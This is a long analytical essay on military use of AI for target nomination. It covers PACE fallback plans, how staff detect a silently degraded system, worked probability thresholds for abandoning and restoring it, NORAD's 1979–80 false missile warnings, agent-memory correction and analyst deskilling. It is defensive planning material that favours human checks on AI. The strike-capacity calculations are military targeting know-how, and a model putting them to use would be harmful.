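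Mission command depends on the commander's intent, a statement of what the operation is for and what the situation should be when it ends. The statement should be a short paragraph that soldiers two levels down can remember. If the intent is to get a brigade across a river by dawn, an artillery battery that loses contact at midnight knows that it should keep firing at launchers within range of the crossing and that it can ignore a depot 80 kilometres away.

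This means fewer decisions need the headquarters. For those that still do, staff need a PACE (primary, alternate, contingency, emergency) plan. MITRE's *Building PACE Capabilities for the Current Threat Environment* (2026) describes the alternate method as common but not as good as the primary one. The contingency method may be slower or less reliable but can do the job, and the emergency method is a last resort. NCSWIC (2023), a council of American officials who coordinate emergency communications, advises keeping the plan as simple as possible. Most PACE plans cover only communications, but PNNL's *Interdependencies*, a leaflet from an American national laboratory, extends PACE to "other critical systems and functions".

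A written plan does not guarantee that a unit has a working backup. In the winter of 2024, a network component failed at the headquarters of the US Army's III Armored Corps during an exercise in the Mojave Desert. For four days the corps had no voice or data link to its division and no backup. Bradley and Almanza write in *PACE on Paper, Silence on the Gun Line* that units routinely treat the PACE (primary, alternate, contingency, emergency) plan as a formality. Several levels of the plan may use the same network, or the plan may name a radio that some divisions have not yet received.

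Any radio transmission can also show the enemy where the sender is, a risk that paper avoids. Breaking Defense (2026) reports that fixed, step-by-step PACE plans have been criticized for this reason, and describes a proposal to split data across many different routes instead.

### Why this doctrine misses silent degradation

These plans take effect when people can see that a system has failed. Under NCSWIC's guidance, users move to the next level when the ones above it have failed. The U.S. Army recognises that a headquarters' shared map can be wrong because of delays, enemy deception or bad reports. But it tells command posts to change to paper maps when network interruptions or the surroundings make it impossible to use a digital map, so a digital map that is wrong but still running would not prompt the change.

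The Modern War Institute's *PACE Communications Card (MDS2)* (2025), an illustrative plan for a division, gives detailed triggers for changing level, including two missed network checks in a row, the loss of more than half of all data for ten minutes, and an alarm for false satellite-navigation signals. The division also returns to voice and paper if shells land in unexpected places or coordinates drift by more than 100 metres. This check on results is useful, but it would miss an accurate strike on the wrong building. The card also makes Maven part of the primary means for five functions and links, so one fault in the platform could affect all five.

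III Armored Corps' plan for artillery data has a similar limit. Its four levels are the tactical internet, radios that work through satellites or relay messages to each other, high-frequency radio, and computers with a separate satellite link. If the AI has labelled a school as a barracks, that error can reach the guns through any of the four.

Mission command can also spread an error. Army doctrine holds that subordinates need a shared understanding of the situation to act effectively on their own. They get part of that understanding from the shared map, so if the map is wrong, several battalions may act on their own initiative in the wrong direction at once.

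The people nearest the enemy may be the first to see that headquarters' picture of the battlefield is wrong. A U.S. Army publication describes a radio report in January 1991 that 55 Iraqi tanks had crossed the Kuwaiti border. One commander alerted two helicopter battalions, while another ordered a unit forward to find the tanks, which would also test the report. A commander can tell subordinates to report anything they see that contradicts headquarters' picture.

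Part of the gap may come from how organisations divide the work. Shelby notes that in banks, one group of offices checks AI quality and another plans for disruption, and the two rarely share a register. A headquarters has the same problem if its signals staff write the PACE plan while its intelligence staff judge the AI's output.

### A PACE plan for target nomination

Suppose a headquarters is busier than the one in the earlier example and uses AI to support 1,000 target nominations a day. Its 20 analysts each work a 12-hour shift, for a total of 240 analyst-hours a day. The times in this plan are invented.

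| Level | Data | Staff | Time per nomination | Nominations a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary: full AI use | All live feeds and the current database | 20 analysts reviewing the AI's nominations | 14 minutes | 1,000 |
| Alternate: AI with independent checking | The same, plus a source the AI has not processed | 20 analysts, with patrols or aircrew to confirm some sites | 1 hour | 240 |
| Contingency: simpler or older tools | Unprocessed imagery, mapping software and a saved copy of the database | 20 analysts, including some who know the older software | 2 hours | 120 |
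| Emergency: paper and voice | Paper maps, printed lists and reports from people who can see the target | 20 analysts, radio operators and runners | 6 hours | 40 |

In an outage, the cell moves down the table until it reaches a level that works. When it suspects that information is wrong, it should go straight to the first level that does not rely on the suspect part. If the vision model is at fault, independent checking may be enough. If someone has altered the live database, the cell needs the saved copy. If the enemy is using inflatable tanks as decoys, unprocessed drone video will show the same decoys, and only a person on the ground or a different type of sensor can help. The plan should therefore state what each level depends on, who can order a change of level, and what evidence they need.

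A cell can change level for only part of its work. CSET recommends that commanders set the time, place and context in which staff may use AI decision support, and adjust its settings as conditions change. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reports that soldiers developing Maven noticed an algorithm performing worse as the weather shifted, and worked with the developers to improve it. A headquarters in that position could move only its bad-weather images to the alternate level and keep full AI use for the rest. Checking the AI's nominations would not recover the targets it missed, so some analysts would also have to search the bad-weather images themselves.

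The contingency level may be harder to provide than it looks. Maven replaced several older systems, so "the older tool" may be several tools, each with its own accounts, data and operators.

Paper and voice procedures need their own check, because people misread maps and mishear numbers. The Modern War Institute's card pairs each handwritten fire mission with a tiny drone that looks at the target. One blink means the position is within 50 metres, and two mean the unit must not fire. Radio time is another constraint. If reading out and repeating back a nomination takes 90 seconds, 40 nominations take an hour of transmission, during which the enemy can locate the sender.

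### How many targets people can handle

The manual capacity of the cell at the contingency level is:

20 analysts × 12 hours ÷ 2 hours per target = 120 targets a day

This is 12 per cent of what the AI supports. Splitting the analysts into a day shift and a night shift of ten each does not change the total. If each analyst loses two hours a day to meals, briefings and handover, capacity falls to 100 targets. If a second analyst also spends half an hour checking each target, it falls to 80.

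MITRE warns that long cyber campaigns now require fallbacks to last longer. If the cell must work this way for weeks and each analyst rests one day in seven, the daily average falls again, to about 69.

Two hours per target may be optimistic. No public source gives the output of a modern targeting cell working without AI, but three comparisons suggest a slower rate.

| Basis for the estimate | Analyst-hours per target | Targets a day |
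|---|---|---|
| The two-hour assumption | 2 | 120 |
| AI makes targeting 50 times faster | 12 | 20 |
| AI lets one person do the work of 100 | 24 | 10 |
| The two hours cover only analysis, which is 3 per cent of the work | 67 | 4 |

The fiftyfold figure combines two claims in CSIS's account: that computer vision made targeting ten times faster, and that language models, according to an unnamed official, made it another five times faster. On those figures, a cell that lost only its language model could still handle 200 targets a day.

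The hundredfold figure compares the 20 people using Maven with the 2003 cell of more than 2,000. Probasco writes that the 2003 cell "benefitted from" those staff, so the number may include many people who supported it from outside. The 2003 staff also worked with the computers and networks of that time. The ratio for a modern cell could therefore be well below a hundred to one.

The lowest estimate is based on a remark by Drew Cukor, the founding director of Project Maven, that analysts once spent 97 per cent of their time gathering data. It applies only if the cell also loses its easy access to images and records. A cell that keeps them on its own computers should do much better, which is a strong reason to store them there. The estimates range from 4 to 120, which is too wide for planning, so the headquarters should count what its own staff produce in a rehearsal.

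The shortfall will also grow as AI improves. Probasco reports that Army leaders hope to use Maven to make 1,000 targeting decisions in an hour, while the manual cell averages ten an hour during its shift. If the AI's daily output rises from 1,000 nominations to 5,000 and the cell still has 20 analysts, the share of the work the cell can cover falls from 12 per cent to 2.4 per cent.

### Which decisions continue, wait or stop

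If 1,000 possible targets keep arriving each day and staff handle 120, the first day alone leaves a backlog of 880, which is more than seven days' work. If staff take targets in order of arrival, a launcher reported on the second morning would wait a week and would have moved by then.

The commander therefore has to divide the 240 analyst-hours before the loss happens. Hours are a better unit than targets, because a launcher in plain view takes less work than a headquarters in a city block.

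| Work that continues | Number a day | Hours each | Total analyst-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enemy weapons that threaten friendly troops now | 60 | 1 | 60 |
| Targets that the next day's operation needs | 30 | 4 | 120 |
| Rechecks of approved strikes that relied on the AI | 15 | 2 | 30 |
| Reserve for unexpected tasks | | | 30 |

The rechecks matter most after silent degradation. An outage doesn't make earlier nominations less reliable, but if the system has been wrong for a week, some targets that officers have already approved may be wrong too. The cell should hold every approved strike that rests only on the suspect AI until someone has rechecked it. At 15 rechecks a day this will be slow, so analysts should begin with the strikes scheduled soonest.

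Fixed targets that no current operation needs can wait, although the cell should confirm that each is still there before anyone strikes it.

Other work should stop. If a tenth of the launchers still in place move each hour, 19 per cent will have moved after two hours, so the cell might cancel any launcher report more than two hours old unless someone has seen the launcher again. The cell should also stop nominating sites near schools and hospitals when it cannot get recent evidence from an independent source. Staff should delete cancelled nominations from the queue so that nobody acts on them when the AI is working again.

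### What to prepare and store

Staff sections already keep running estimates, which are continuous assessments of the facts, assumptions, friendly forces, enemy activity and civilian situation in their area. The cell should print these estimates at every change of shift, with the time on each page. If the AI wrote an estimate, the printout will preserve the AI's errors, so each page should separate what a person has confirmed from what comes only from the AI.

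Staff need several saved copies of the target database, because they may not know when the corruption began. Seven daily copies and eight weekly ones reach back about two months. If 3 per cent of buildings change use each year, as assumed earlier, only about 0.5 per cent will have changed since the oldest copy was made. For buildings, an old but clean copy is therefore nearly as good as a new one, but it is useless for launchers.

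Every unit should have the commander's intent on paper, together with standing limits on the use of force. These limits state who may approve each type of strike, what evidence that person needs, which sites are protected and which decisions the commander has not delegated. They need some detail. In the Modern War Institute's *Prologue*, a short story that accompanies the communications card, a general loses his network during a Russian attack and lets platoon leaders approve their own fire on the sole condition that they positively identify the target. That could work for a tank on an open road, but before firing on a building, a platoon leader would also need to know whether civilians are inside and what stands next door.

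Contact lists should cover more than the chain of command. For each area, the cell needs to know which patrol, aircrew or allied unit could look at a site, how to reach them, and how to verify the identity of whoever answers. For verification, the card uses a pair of code words that changes daily.

Allies need the same forms. Bradley and Almanza say that no standard multinational approach to PACE exists, and that passing data through liaison officers, as allies do now, is slow. In the story, a British request for a strike fails because British and American systems write coordinates differently. The card therefore requires everyone to name the map reference system aloud and to give at least eight digits, which locate a point to within ten metres.

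### Whether a slower force loses

A commander may object that this preparation is for a slower way of fighting that loses. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* (Gallitelli, 2025) argues that a force must keep a faster tempo than its adversary and act effectively first, though it also warns against relying too heavily on AI. The U.S. Army likewise says that success requires making and carrying out effective decisions faster than the enemy.

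Slowing some decisions keeps the others fast. In the example, analysts can spend an hour on each of the 60 most urgent targets on the day it appears because they have set the depots aside. This means the force gives up many useful strikes, and the planner should say how many.

Suppose the AI has degraded until 20% of its nominations are wrong, and analysts with 14 minutes for each nomination catch half of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 nominations, they approve 800 correct ones and 100 wrong ones. At the alternate level, they review only 240 nominations but have an hour for each and catch 90% of the wrong ones, so they approve 192 correct ones and about 5 wrong ones.

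The number of correct strikes lost by using the slower method depends on how many targets the force can strike. The American campaign against Iran averaged about 342 a day over its first 38 days. At that rate, and with targets chosen at random from the approved list, full AI use would produce 304 correct strikes and 38 wrong ones a day. Independent checking would avoid 33 of the wrong strikes but give up 112 of the correct ones. A commander might accept that in a city, but not when the 112 targets left unstruck include launchers about to fire on friendly troops.

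Fast advice can also slow a team down. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes a war game in July 2025 in which a team asked an AI system for a plan almost as soon as the rules allowed. The plan ignored limits on resources. The players realised this half an hour into the game, but one still said, "The machine said it was okay." They took so long to change the plan that they nearly lost. This was one team using GPT-4o, a model that is now long out of date, so it is weak evidence of how often current AI makes such mistakes. The players' reluctance to abandon their initial plan is a more lasting problem.

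Delegation can recover some of the lost speed. If units in the field handle 30 of the 60 urgent targets themselves, the headquarters saves 30 analyst-hours, enough for 15 more targets of average difficulty. Subordinates' readiness for this depends partly on how the force used AI beforehand. *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management* argues that AI can condense information for front-line commanders while preserving their autonomy. Wilcox and Metcalf fear that heavy reliance on AI will erode the trust and initiative that mission command needs. The same software could lead to either outcome. The U.S. Army warns that better views of the front line tempt senior officers to direct subordinates' actions, and subordinates used to such direction will have had little practice in deciding alone.

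Some decisions cannot be slowed down. A missile-defence crew with seconds to react cannot use a method that takes two hours. Its fallback has to be another automatic system that does not share the suspect part, along with shelters and dispersed units to limit the harm from missiles that get through.

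## Deciding when to stop relying on the system and when to return to it

A fallback is useful only if somebody orders the staff to use it in time. If the officer responsible gives that order while the system is sound, the staff switch to a slower method and the force loses targets it could have hit. Staying with a faulty system gives the commander wrong targets, perhaps for weeks.

Fear of switching away from the system needlessly, or of relying on it when it is faulty, can keep an officer from deciding at all. After a needless switch, the cell produces fewer targets that same day, and everyone knows who ordered it. An ignored fault may never be discovered, so the officer is tempted to ask for one more check. After a disaster like Minab, the same officer may be afraid both to keep the system running and to halt a campaign, and may pass the question upwards. In both cases the AI stays on while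 the staff wait, so delay has the same effect as a decision to carry on, as it did when Allied commanders wanted certain proof before replacing a broken cipher.

### What an alarm is worth

The commander can avoid much of this by deciding in advance how much evidence is enough. To illustrate with hypothetical numbers, suppose the target-nomination cell runs a daily check, such as a set of tests with known answers. On any given day, the system has a 0.5 per cent chance of being faulty. The check detects 90 per cent of faults and raises a false alarm on 5 per cent of the days when the system is sound.

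Over 10,000 such days, the system has a fault on 50, and the check detects 45 of them. It also raises about 498 false alarms on the 9,950 sound days. The chance that any one alarm is real is therefore:

(0.005 × 0.9) ÷ (0.005 × 0.9 + 0.995 × 0.05) = 0.083, or about 8 per cent

Staff who hear that a check is "90 per cent reliable" may assume that an alarm means a 90 per cent chance of a fault, which is more than ten times the true figure.

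The cell then runs a second check, which works differently but has the same error rates. The second check confirms about 40 of the 45 real alarms and repeats about 25 of the 498 false ones, so if both checks raise an alarm, the chance of a fault is 62 per cent. If the second check finds nothing, the chance falls to 0.9 per cent.

Whether an 8 or 62 per cent chance of a fault is enough to justify switching depends on how much harm each mistake would do. If carrying on with a fault does nine times as much harm as switching needlessly, switching is the better choice when the chance of a fault, *p*, satisfies 9 × *p* > 1 − *p*, or when *p* is above 10 per cent. One alarm (8 per cent) therefore justifies extra checking, and two (62 per cent) justify switching.

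The extra check is well worth doing. If a needless switch is a loss of 1 unit, carrying on after a single alarm has an expected loss of 0.083 × 9, or 0.75. Running the extra check and acting on its result lowers the expected loss to 0.12, not counting any harm done while the staff wait.

The threshold should differ between kinds of work, because the costs do.

| Work the AI supports | Cost of carrying on with a fault, in needless switches | Revert above | Alarms needed |
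|---|---|---|---|
| Targets near schools and hospitals | 99 | 1 per cent | One |
| Ordinary targets | 9 | 10 per cent | Two |
| Missile defence with a weak fallback | 1 | 50 per cent | Two |
| Missile defence with almost no fallback | 0.25 | 80 per cent | Three |

The answer also depends on how likely a fault was before the alarm, which nobody knows precisely. For ordinary targets, the two-alarm rule holds if the daily chance of a fault is between about 0.03 and 0.6 per cent. The assumed 0.5 per cent is close to the top of that range, so a cell that has underestimated how often faults occur may need to revert after one alarm. It may also need to do so on the day after a supplier changes the model. If the chance of a fault that day is 5 per cent, a single alarm raises it to 49 per cent.

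A long run without alarms is evidence only against faults that the check can detect. If faults arose at the same rate but the check could detect none of them, there would be a 39 per cent chance that at least one had appeared within 100 days.

### When two alarms count as one

The 62 per cent figure assumes that the two checks go wrong independently. If both score the AI against the same list of answers, and the list contains several mistyped answers, both will raise an alarm about a sound system. If the list caused half of the first check's false alarms, two alarms would mean only a 13 per cent chance of a fault. If the two checks always agreed, the chance would stay at 8 per cent however many times the staff ran them.

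Sometimes one check is also run only when another has raised a doubt. According to Albergotti, in the last day or two before a strike like the one at Minab, people would usually look over the targets and, if they noticed an anomaly, ask for computer-vision software to compare satellite images of the site. It is unclear whether anyone asked for this before the Minab strike. The software therefore examines only the targets that a person already doubts. If reviewers notice half of the wrong targets, and the software catches nine in ten of those it examines, the sequence catches 45 per cent of the wrong targets. Running both checks on every target would catch 95 per cent if the checks were independent.

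Before counting alarms, the cell should trace each check to its data, its model and the people who run it. It can also put a deliberate error into one source on a test network and see which alarms go off.

### The false missile warnings of 1979 and 1980

Several times during the Cold War, American duty officers had to decide within minutes whether to believe a computer's warning of a missile attack. The computer belonged to the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the joint US and Canadian headquarters that watches for such attacks.

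On 9 November 1979 the US missile warning system reported a mass Soviet attack. Senators Hart and Goldwater told the Senate in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation’s Missile Attack Warning System* (1980) that the cause was simulated data that had accidentally entered the live system. The National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, traces this to routine testing of an overworked computer. Officers took roughly six minutes to confirm from satellites and radars that no attack was under way. The military then moved its testing to a separate computer.

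The failures of June 1980 had a different cause, and the layout of the warning system helps explain why crews recognised the warnings as false. Satellites detected the heat of a missile's motor, and radars then tracked the missile, so a single natural event was unlikely to trigger a false warning from both. The satellites and the radars that watched for submarine-launched missiles sent their data directly to NORAD, the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled American nuclear bombers and land-based missiles, and the Pentagon's main and alternate command centres. NORAD also sent its own analysis to the other three command posts. A duty officer at SAC could therefore compare two displays, one fed by the sensors and one by NORAD.

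At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June, SAC's display, which was fed by NORAD, showed two submarine-launched missiles. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. SAC telephoned NORAD, whose staff had no sign of a launch, but the SAC duty controller still sent bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. After the display cleared, the crews shut down the engines but stayed on board. Then SAC's display showed land-based missiles, and some minutes later the Pentagon's showed submarine-launched missiles.

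Hart and Goldwater found that all the command posts decided within minutes that the data were wrong. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow the pattern of a real attack, and different command posts were seeing different numbers. A headquarters could make similar comparisons with its AI. If two cells open the same target record and see different assessments, staff can tell without visiting the site that at least one is wrong.

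Ending the alert took much longer. It lasted about 30 minutes, according to the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memo to President Carter. The Pentagon's duty officer called a more senior conference, partly to make sure everybody knew there was no threat. But calling that conference triggered standard measures for surviving an attack, and the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off even though NORAD had already judged the warning false. A headquarters that stops relying on its AI needs a message for ending the alarm that is separate from the procedure for raising it and just as clear.

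The cause was a faulty chip in the equipment that turned NORAD's analysis into messages. NORAD constantly sent messages to show that its lines were working. These messages had the same format as an attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles, and the chip randomly replaced some of the zeros with twos. NORAD's staff had no display of what the other command posts were receiving.

The chip had already caused a six-second false warning on 28 May. Officers recognised it as an anomaly and took no action, but analysts began investigating. After 3 June, engineers added software to recognise the error if it recurred. On 6 June NORAD ran its computers in the same configuration to try to reproduce the error, and succeeded. The false data reached SAC, which sent its crews to their aircraft again, and the new software did not immediately identify the problem. According to a NORAD paper by Budura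 (1980), *3/6 June False Indications*, NORAD reported about three and a half minutes after the first false display that there was no threat. The false numbers continued for about ten minutes more. NORAD then switched to a backup computer until it could verify its repairs.

NORAD added a display of its outgoing messages and software to check that they matched the original data. It also removed missile numbers from the line-test message. SAC had told its duty officer to alert the crews at any sign of attack, but now required the officer, in most conditions, to compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor data first. Budura's paper adds that SAC would wait for direct sensor data or for NORAD to declare enough confidence in its own system. GAO reported in 1981 that the changes should prevent similar alerts, but its later testimony to Congress, *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*, reported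 that false events had continued.

*False Missile Alerts*, a memo from defence secretary Harold Brown to Carter (1980), explained that duty officers quickly dismissed most ambiguous events and that SAC took precautions over a few. *Time* quotes Brown's assurance that nobody would take an irretrievable step on the basis of ambiguous computer data, and the crews' precautions were reversible. Hart and Goldwater were less sure that the crews could have handled a real attack that began with false data. The same worry applies to AI, because an enemy who can set off false alarms could make a headquarters switch to its slower method an hour before an offensive. That is a reason to withdraw only the suspect part of the AI and to check whether the enemy gains from the switch.

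### Levels of trust and who sets them

NORAD often used a first step that took little effort. From January 1979 to June 1980, duty officers held 3,850 conferences at the lowest level, or about seven a day. Only four events led to a conference at the next level, and none led to the level that would have brought in the president. A headquarters can set similar levels of trust in an AI system. These rules for the cell's ordinary targets are invented.

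| Level of trust | When it applies | What the staff do | Who orders it | Time limit and default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | No unexplained alarm | Review nominations as usual | Watch officer | One day; becomes guarded if nobody has run the daily check |
| Guarded | One alarm or a change of model | Run an independent check and hold strikes that rest only on the AI | Watch officer | Four hours; becomes withdrawn if nobody has decided |
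| Withdrawn | Two independent alarms, or no decision in time | Use a fallback that avoids the suspect part | Head of targeting | None, but the head of targeting reviews it daily |
| Trial | Staff have repaired the fault and the system has passed its tests | Run the AI alongside the fallback | Chief of staff | One week; returns to withdrawn if nobody approves full use |

Each post needs a named person and a deputy on every shift to decide how far to trust the system. The watch officer can lower trust without asking permission, because the step is easy to reverse and delay could do harm. Only a more senior officer can raise it again, and that officer should not be responsible for the system's output.

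The time limit for the check depends on the pace of work. A cell that handles 1,000 nominations a day gets through about 167 in four hours. If a fifth of them are wrong and analysts catch half of those, they will approve about 17 wrong ones during the check. Holding the strikes until the check is finished keeps the cell from acting on these mistakes. A cell with 100 nominations a day could allow more time for the check.

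Although the chance of a fault after one alarm is only 8 per cent, the expected loss from switching to the fallback is 0.92 units, close to the 0.75 from carrying on. An automatic switch after four hours therefore gives up little, and it makes it harder for officers to avoid deciding whether to keep relying on the system. Missile defence may need to stay with the system by default, because a crew with no adequate fallback is usually safer with a doubtful system than with none.

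Grave harm should also count as a trigger. Hudson (2026), in *America’s AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*, objects that no American rule requires a pause, an independent audit and a public account after a strike that seriously harms civilians. A pause in all AI use could endanger troops, and the AI may have played no part in the mistake. A headquarters could still move the system to the guarded level for targets based on the same kind of record. After a strike on a school with an outdated entry, the guarded level would apply to every building whose entry was equally old.

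Software can help enforce the levels. Richard and colleagues describe rules that a separate program applies just before a model's output becomes an action. At the guarded level, such a program could block an agent's nomination until an officer approves it, so the restriction would not depend on a tired analyst remembering it. Where no test can settle whether a system is sound, Richard and colleagues would have a named owner accept the remaining uncertainty for a limited time.

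### Finding when the fault began

Every decision since the fault began is suspect, so the staff have to work out when it began. Their first estimate is the day after the control chart's score was last at zero. In the earlier example, the alarm came on day 12 and the score was last at zero on day 5, which correctly points to day 6. In practice the estimate can be several days out, so the review should go back to the last date for which the cell has independent evidence that the system was sound.

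Logs can show what went wrong. Richard and colleagues describe replaying an agent's task with recorded copies of everything it received from databases and searches, so that staff can change one thing at a time. If an agent has been routing convoys around a bridge, they can remove the note listing the bridge as destroyed and run the task again. If the convoys now cross the bridge, the note was the cause. However, a replay covers only what the log recorded, and few systems record where each note in an agent's memory came from. The software must be set up beforehand to save each note's origin when it creates the note.

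The diagnosis determines how much work the review will take. At 1,000 nominations a day, seven days produce 7,000 to examine. If each takes two hours, the review would use all of the cell's 240 analyst-hours a day for 58 days. If the fault affected only pictures of snow, and these made up a tenth of the total, the review would take six days.

After rechecking upcoming strikes, analysts should search the records of past strikes for civilian harm, damage reports that relied on the same faulty output, and other targets with the same kind of error. A mistaken strike may also have distorted later plans, for example if the staff counted an enemy headquarters as destroyed when the bomb had hit an office next door.

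The aftermath of Minab shows the weakness of making a review depend on an order. By early July, nobody had ordered the standard third-stage assessment. An episode Cohen recounts may have discouraged the Defense Intelligence Agency from starting one itself. A year earlier, the agency had assessed the strikes on Iran's nuclear sites without being expressly asked, and its findings undermined President Trump's public claims. The defence secretary was angry with the agency's leaders, and its director, Jeffrey Kruse, later lost his job.

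The Minab investigators submitted an initial report in April. A US official told CNN that the investigation had been delayed since then because it had to examine failures that went back years and involved many layers. That may justify taking time to determine who was at fault, but other units did not need that finding to recheck old entries. A headquarters should make the review automatic whenever it withdraws an AI system, and within a day or two send every unit that used the system a short notice of what to recheck.

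### Correcting records and agents' memories

Richard and colleagues divide correction into three tasks: deciding which stored items are still valid, applying each correction to everything that depends on the corrected item, and setting a new baseline for the system.

Suppose a patrol reports that the bridge is standing. The agent may now hold an old note and a new one, with no way to tell which takes precedence. Someone must decide, and mark the old note as withdrawn. Deleting it is not enough, because the agent may already have used it in a summary of supply routes, passed that summary to a second agent and drawn up next week's convoy plan.

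One remedy is to restore a saved copy of the agent's memory from before the error. This also discards everything correct that the agent has learned since, such as the location of a new minefield. The alternative is to record which summaries, copies and actions came from each note, so that software can find and repair them. Repairs take time, and an uncorrected copy can still send a convoy the wrong way, so the staff should hold any plan that used the faulty note until the repairs are finished.

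Central Command's changes after Minab deal mainly with finding bad records. The Yeshiva World, summarising a Bloomberg report, says the command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven. The platform can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. The command also uses more open-source information about civilian activity and has strengthened the procedures for refreshing planned targets before anyone authorises a strike.

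The open-source information is probably the most useful of these changes, since it could reveal that a building is a school even when the official entry calls it a barracks. An AI check that relied on the same entry would add little. More flags may not help much either if commanders can bypass them, as they reportedly did before the war. No one has published figures on how many wrong targets the new checks catch.

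Maven still cannot correct the military's authoritative databases by itself. This restriction is sensible because a compromised system that could rewrite them could do lasting damage. But it means that a flagged error stays in the database until a person corrects it, and the same building can reappear on the next target list. Each flagged entry should therefore have an owner and a deadline, and the command should block strikes that depend on the entry until the owner has resolved it.

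### Returning to the system in stages

A fault's disappearance is a poor reason to start relying on the system again if nobody knows why it disappeared. NORAD's false warning of 28 May cleared after six seconds, and the same chip failed again six days later.

Once the staff have fixed the cause, they need to test the repair. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that the repair did not work. One clean result from a check with the error rates above lowers this to 4 per cent, and a second, from an independent check, lowers it to 0.5 per cent. The commander might set the threshold for return at 1 per cent, well below the 10 per cent for reversion, so that the cell does not switch back and forth with every small shift in the evidence.

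The tests must include the kind of case that failed, and the cell must count every run. A faulty system passes this check one time in ten, so if staff try ten independent versions, all faulty, and report only the best result, they will pass a faulty system about 65 per cent of the time. Staff should run the tests on a copy that cannot send anything to users. In November 1979 test data reached the live warning system, and on 6 June 1980 an attempt to reproduce a fault sent bomber crews to their aircraft.

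During the trial, the AI processes live data while the staff continue to decide by the fallback method. If they assess 120 targets a day by hand, in three days they can compare 360 of their assessments with the AI's and investigate the disagreements. The AI can then take over work where mistakes are easy to reverse, such as sorting reports, and after that the assessment of ordinary targets. Sites near schools and hospitals should come last.

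If the repair involved a new model, the old accuracy figures no longer apply, and the cell has to measure normal performance again. Richard and colleagues suggest that an authority could approve a limited range of changes in advance, so that a minor update does not require a full review. They suggest it could also require new approval whenever the system's behaviour changes markedly, a practice they draw from aviation and nuclear power.

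After a recent bad failure, staff may wait too long to return to the system. Independent checking prevents some wrong strikes, but the command also misses some correct ones. Once the fault is gone, the command still misses correct strikes but gains much less protection. At the daily review, the head of targeting should therefore state what evidence is still missing, who is collecting it and when it will arrive.

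## Keeping staff able to work without the system

The cell's plan for working by hand assumed that 20 analysts could produce 120 target nominations a day, at two hours per nomination. If only seven still know how to do the work, they will produce 42 a day.

Analysts who did the work for years before relying on AI may have forgotten parts of it, but a refresher will usually help them relearn those parts. Analysts who arrived after the AI may never have learned the work, and they need a full course. Rosen and Anderson-Samways list "deskilling" among the risks of military decision support but cite no measurements of it. Most of the evidence on deskilling comes from other fields.

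### How quickly unused skills fade

In 1998 Winfred Arthur, Winston Bennett and two colleagues combined 189 results from 53 articles that tested people at the end of training and again after a period without practice. They expressed the change in scores in standard deviations, a measure of how much people's scores differ from one another. After a loss of one standard deviation, the average person does better than only about 16 per cent of newly trained people. *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (Tatel, 2023) breaks down 178 of the results. The last column below uses the bell curve to convert each loss into the same kind of percentage.

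| Time without practice | Number of results | Average change (standard deviations) | Newly trained people whom the average person still outperforms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 day | 3 | +0.02 | 51 per cent |
| 1 to 7 days | 89 | −1.01 | 16 per cent |
| 8 to 14 days | 13 | −1.52 | 6 per cent |
| 15 to 28 days | 19 | −0.93 | 18 per cent |
| 29 to 90 days | 33 | −0.65 | 26 per cent |
| 91 to 180 days | 7 | −1.39 | 8 per cent |
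| 181 to 365 days | 11 | −1.03 | 15 per cent |
| More than 365 days | 3 | −1.27 | 10 per cent |

People do not forget more in two weeks than in three months, so the uneven figures must partly reflect the different tasks behind each row. The figure for more than a year is based on three results, and Tatel's text gives it as −1.40 rather than the table's −1.27. The table is good evidence that unused skills fade, but a planner cannot use it to decide how often staff should practise.

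Tatel collected a much larger set of studies, including more with long gaps, but only of tasks that involve physical movement. The journal version, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), estimates that people lose half of what training added to their accuracy after about 6.5 months, and half of what it added to their speed after about 13 months. Analysts returning to manual work may therefore work fast enough to seem competent while making more mistakes. But the two estimates are hard to separate because people can slow down to be more accurate.

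The mental parts of a task seem to fade sooner than the physical parts. The 1998 analysis, which included tasks such as memorising nonsense syllables, found that accuracy fell by 1.01 standard deviations in the first week. When Tatel repeated it using only studies of physical procedures from the same era, the loss was 0.13. *The Doing* (Gawron, 2019), a review of skill-retention research, describes a 1972 study of simulated spaceflight in which people's steering declined only moderately during the first three months without practice, while their performance of procedures had declined strongly after one month. Staff work is mostly procedure and judgement, so it is safer to assume the faster rate.

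Losses of knowledge and skill appear smaller after workplace training. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training* combined 111 results and found an average loss of 0.38 standard deviations, with no clear linear link to the time since training.

Relearning is also much quicker than learning. According to a review that Gawron cites, people typically regained their old level in fewer than half the practice trials they had originally needed. With a day's warning of an outage, a cell could recover a good deal of its skill, but a cell that discovers a fault in the middle of a battle has no time to practise.

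### Skills that fade while people keep working

Analysts who use AI still handle targets every day, which might keep their underlying skills alive. Airline pilots are in a similar position because they supervise an autopilot and a navigation computer. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots, who averaged almost 18,000 flying hours, in a Boeing 747 simulator.

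The pilots' hand-flying skills were mostly intact, although only two of the 16 said they at least sometimes practised without both the autopilot and the display that tells them how to steer. They did worse at navigating without the computer, which all 16 had learned thoroughly but none had practised recently. Seven misjudged the point at which to abandon the landing approach, six then flew the wrong heading, and only one completed the whole exercise without a significant error. Most could still operate the old radio equipment. They made mistakes because they lost track of where the aircraft was and what had to happen next.

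Pilots whose minds wandered more during the navigation test made more errors, with a correlation of 0.56. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots may keep their navigation skills if they follow along as the computer navigates, and lose them if they don't. The correlation fits that explanation but can't prove it, since weak navigators might also be more easily distracted. The researchers also tested each pilot only once, so they inferred the loss of skill from the pilots' earlier training.

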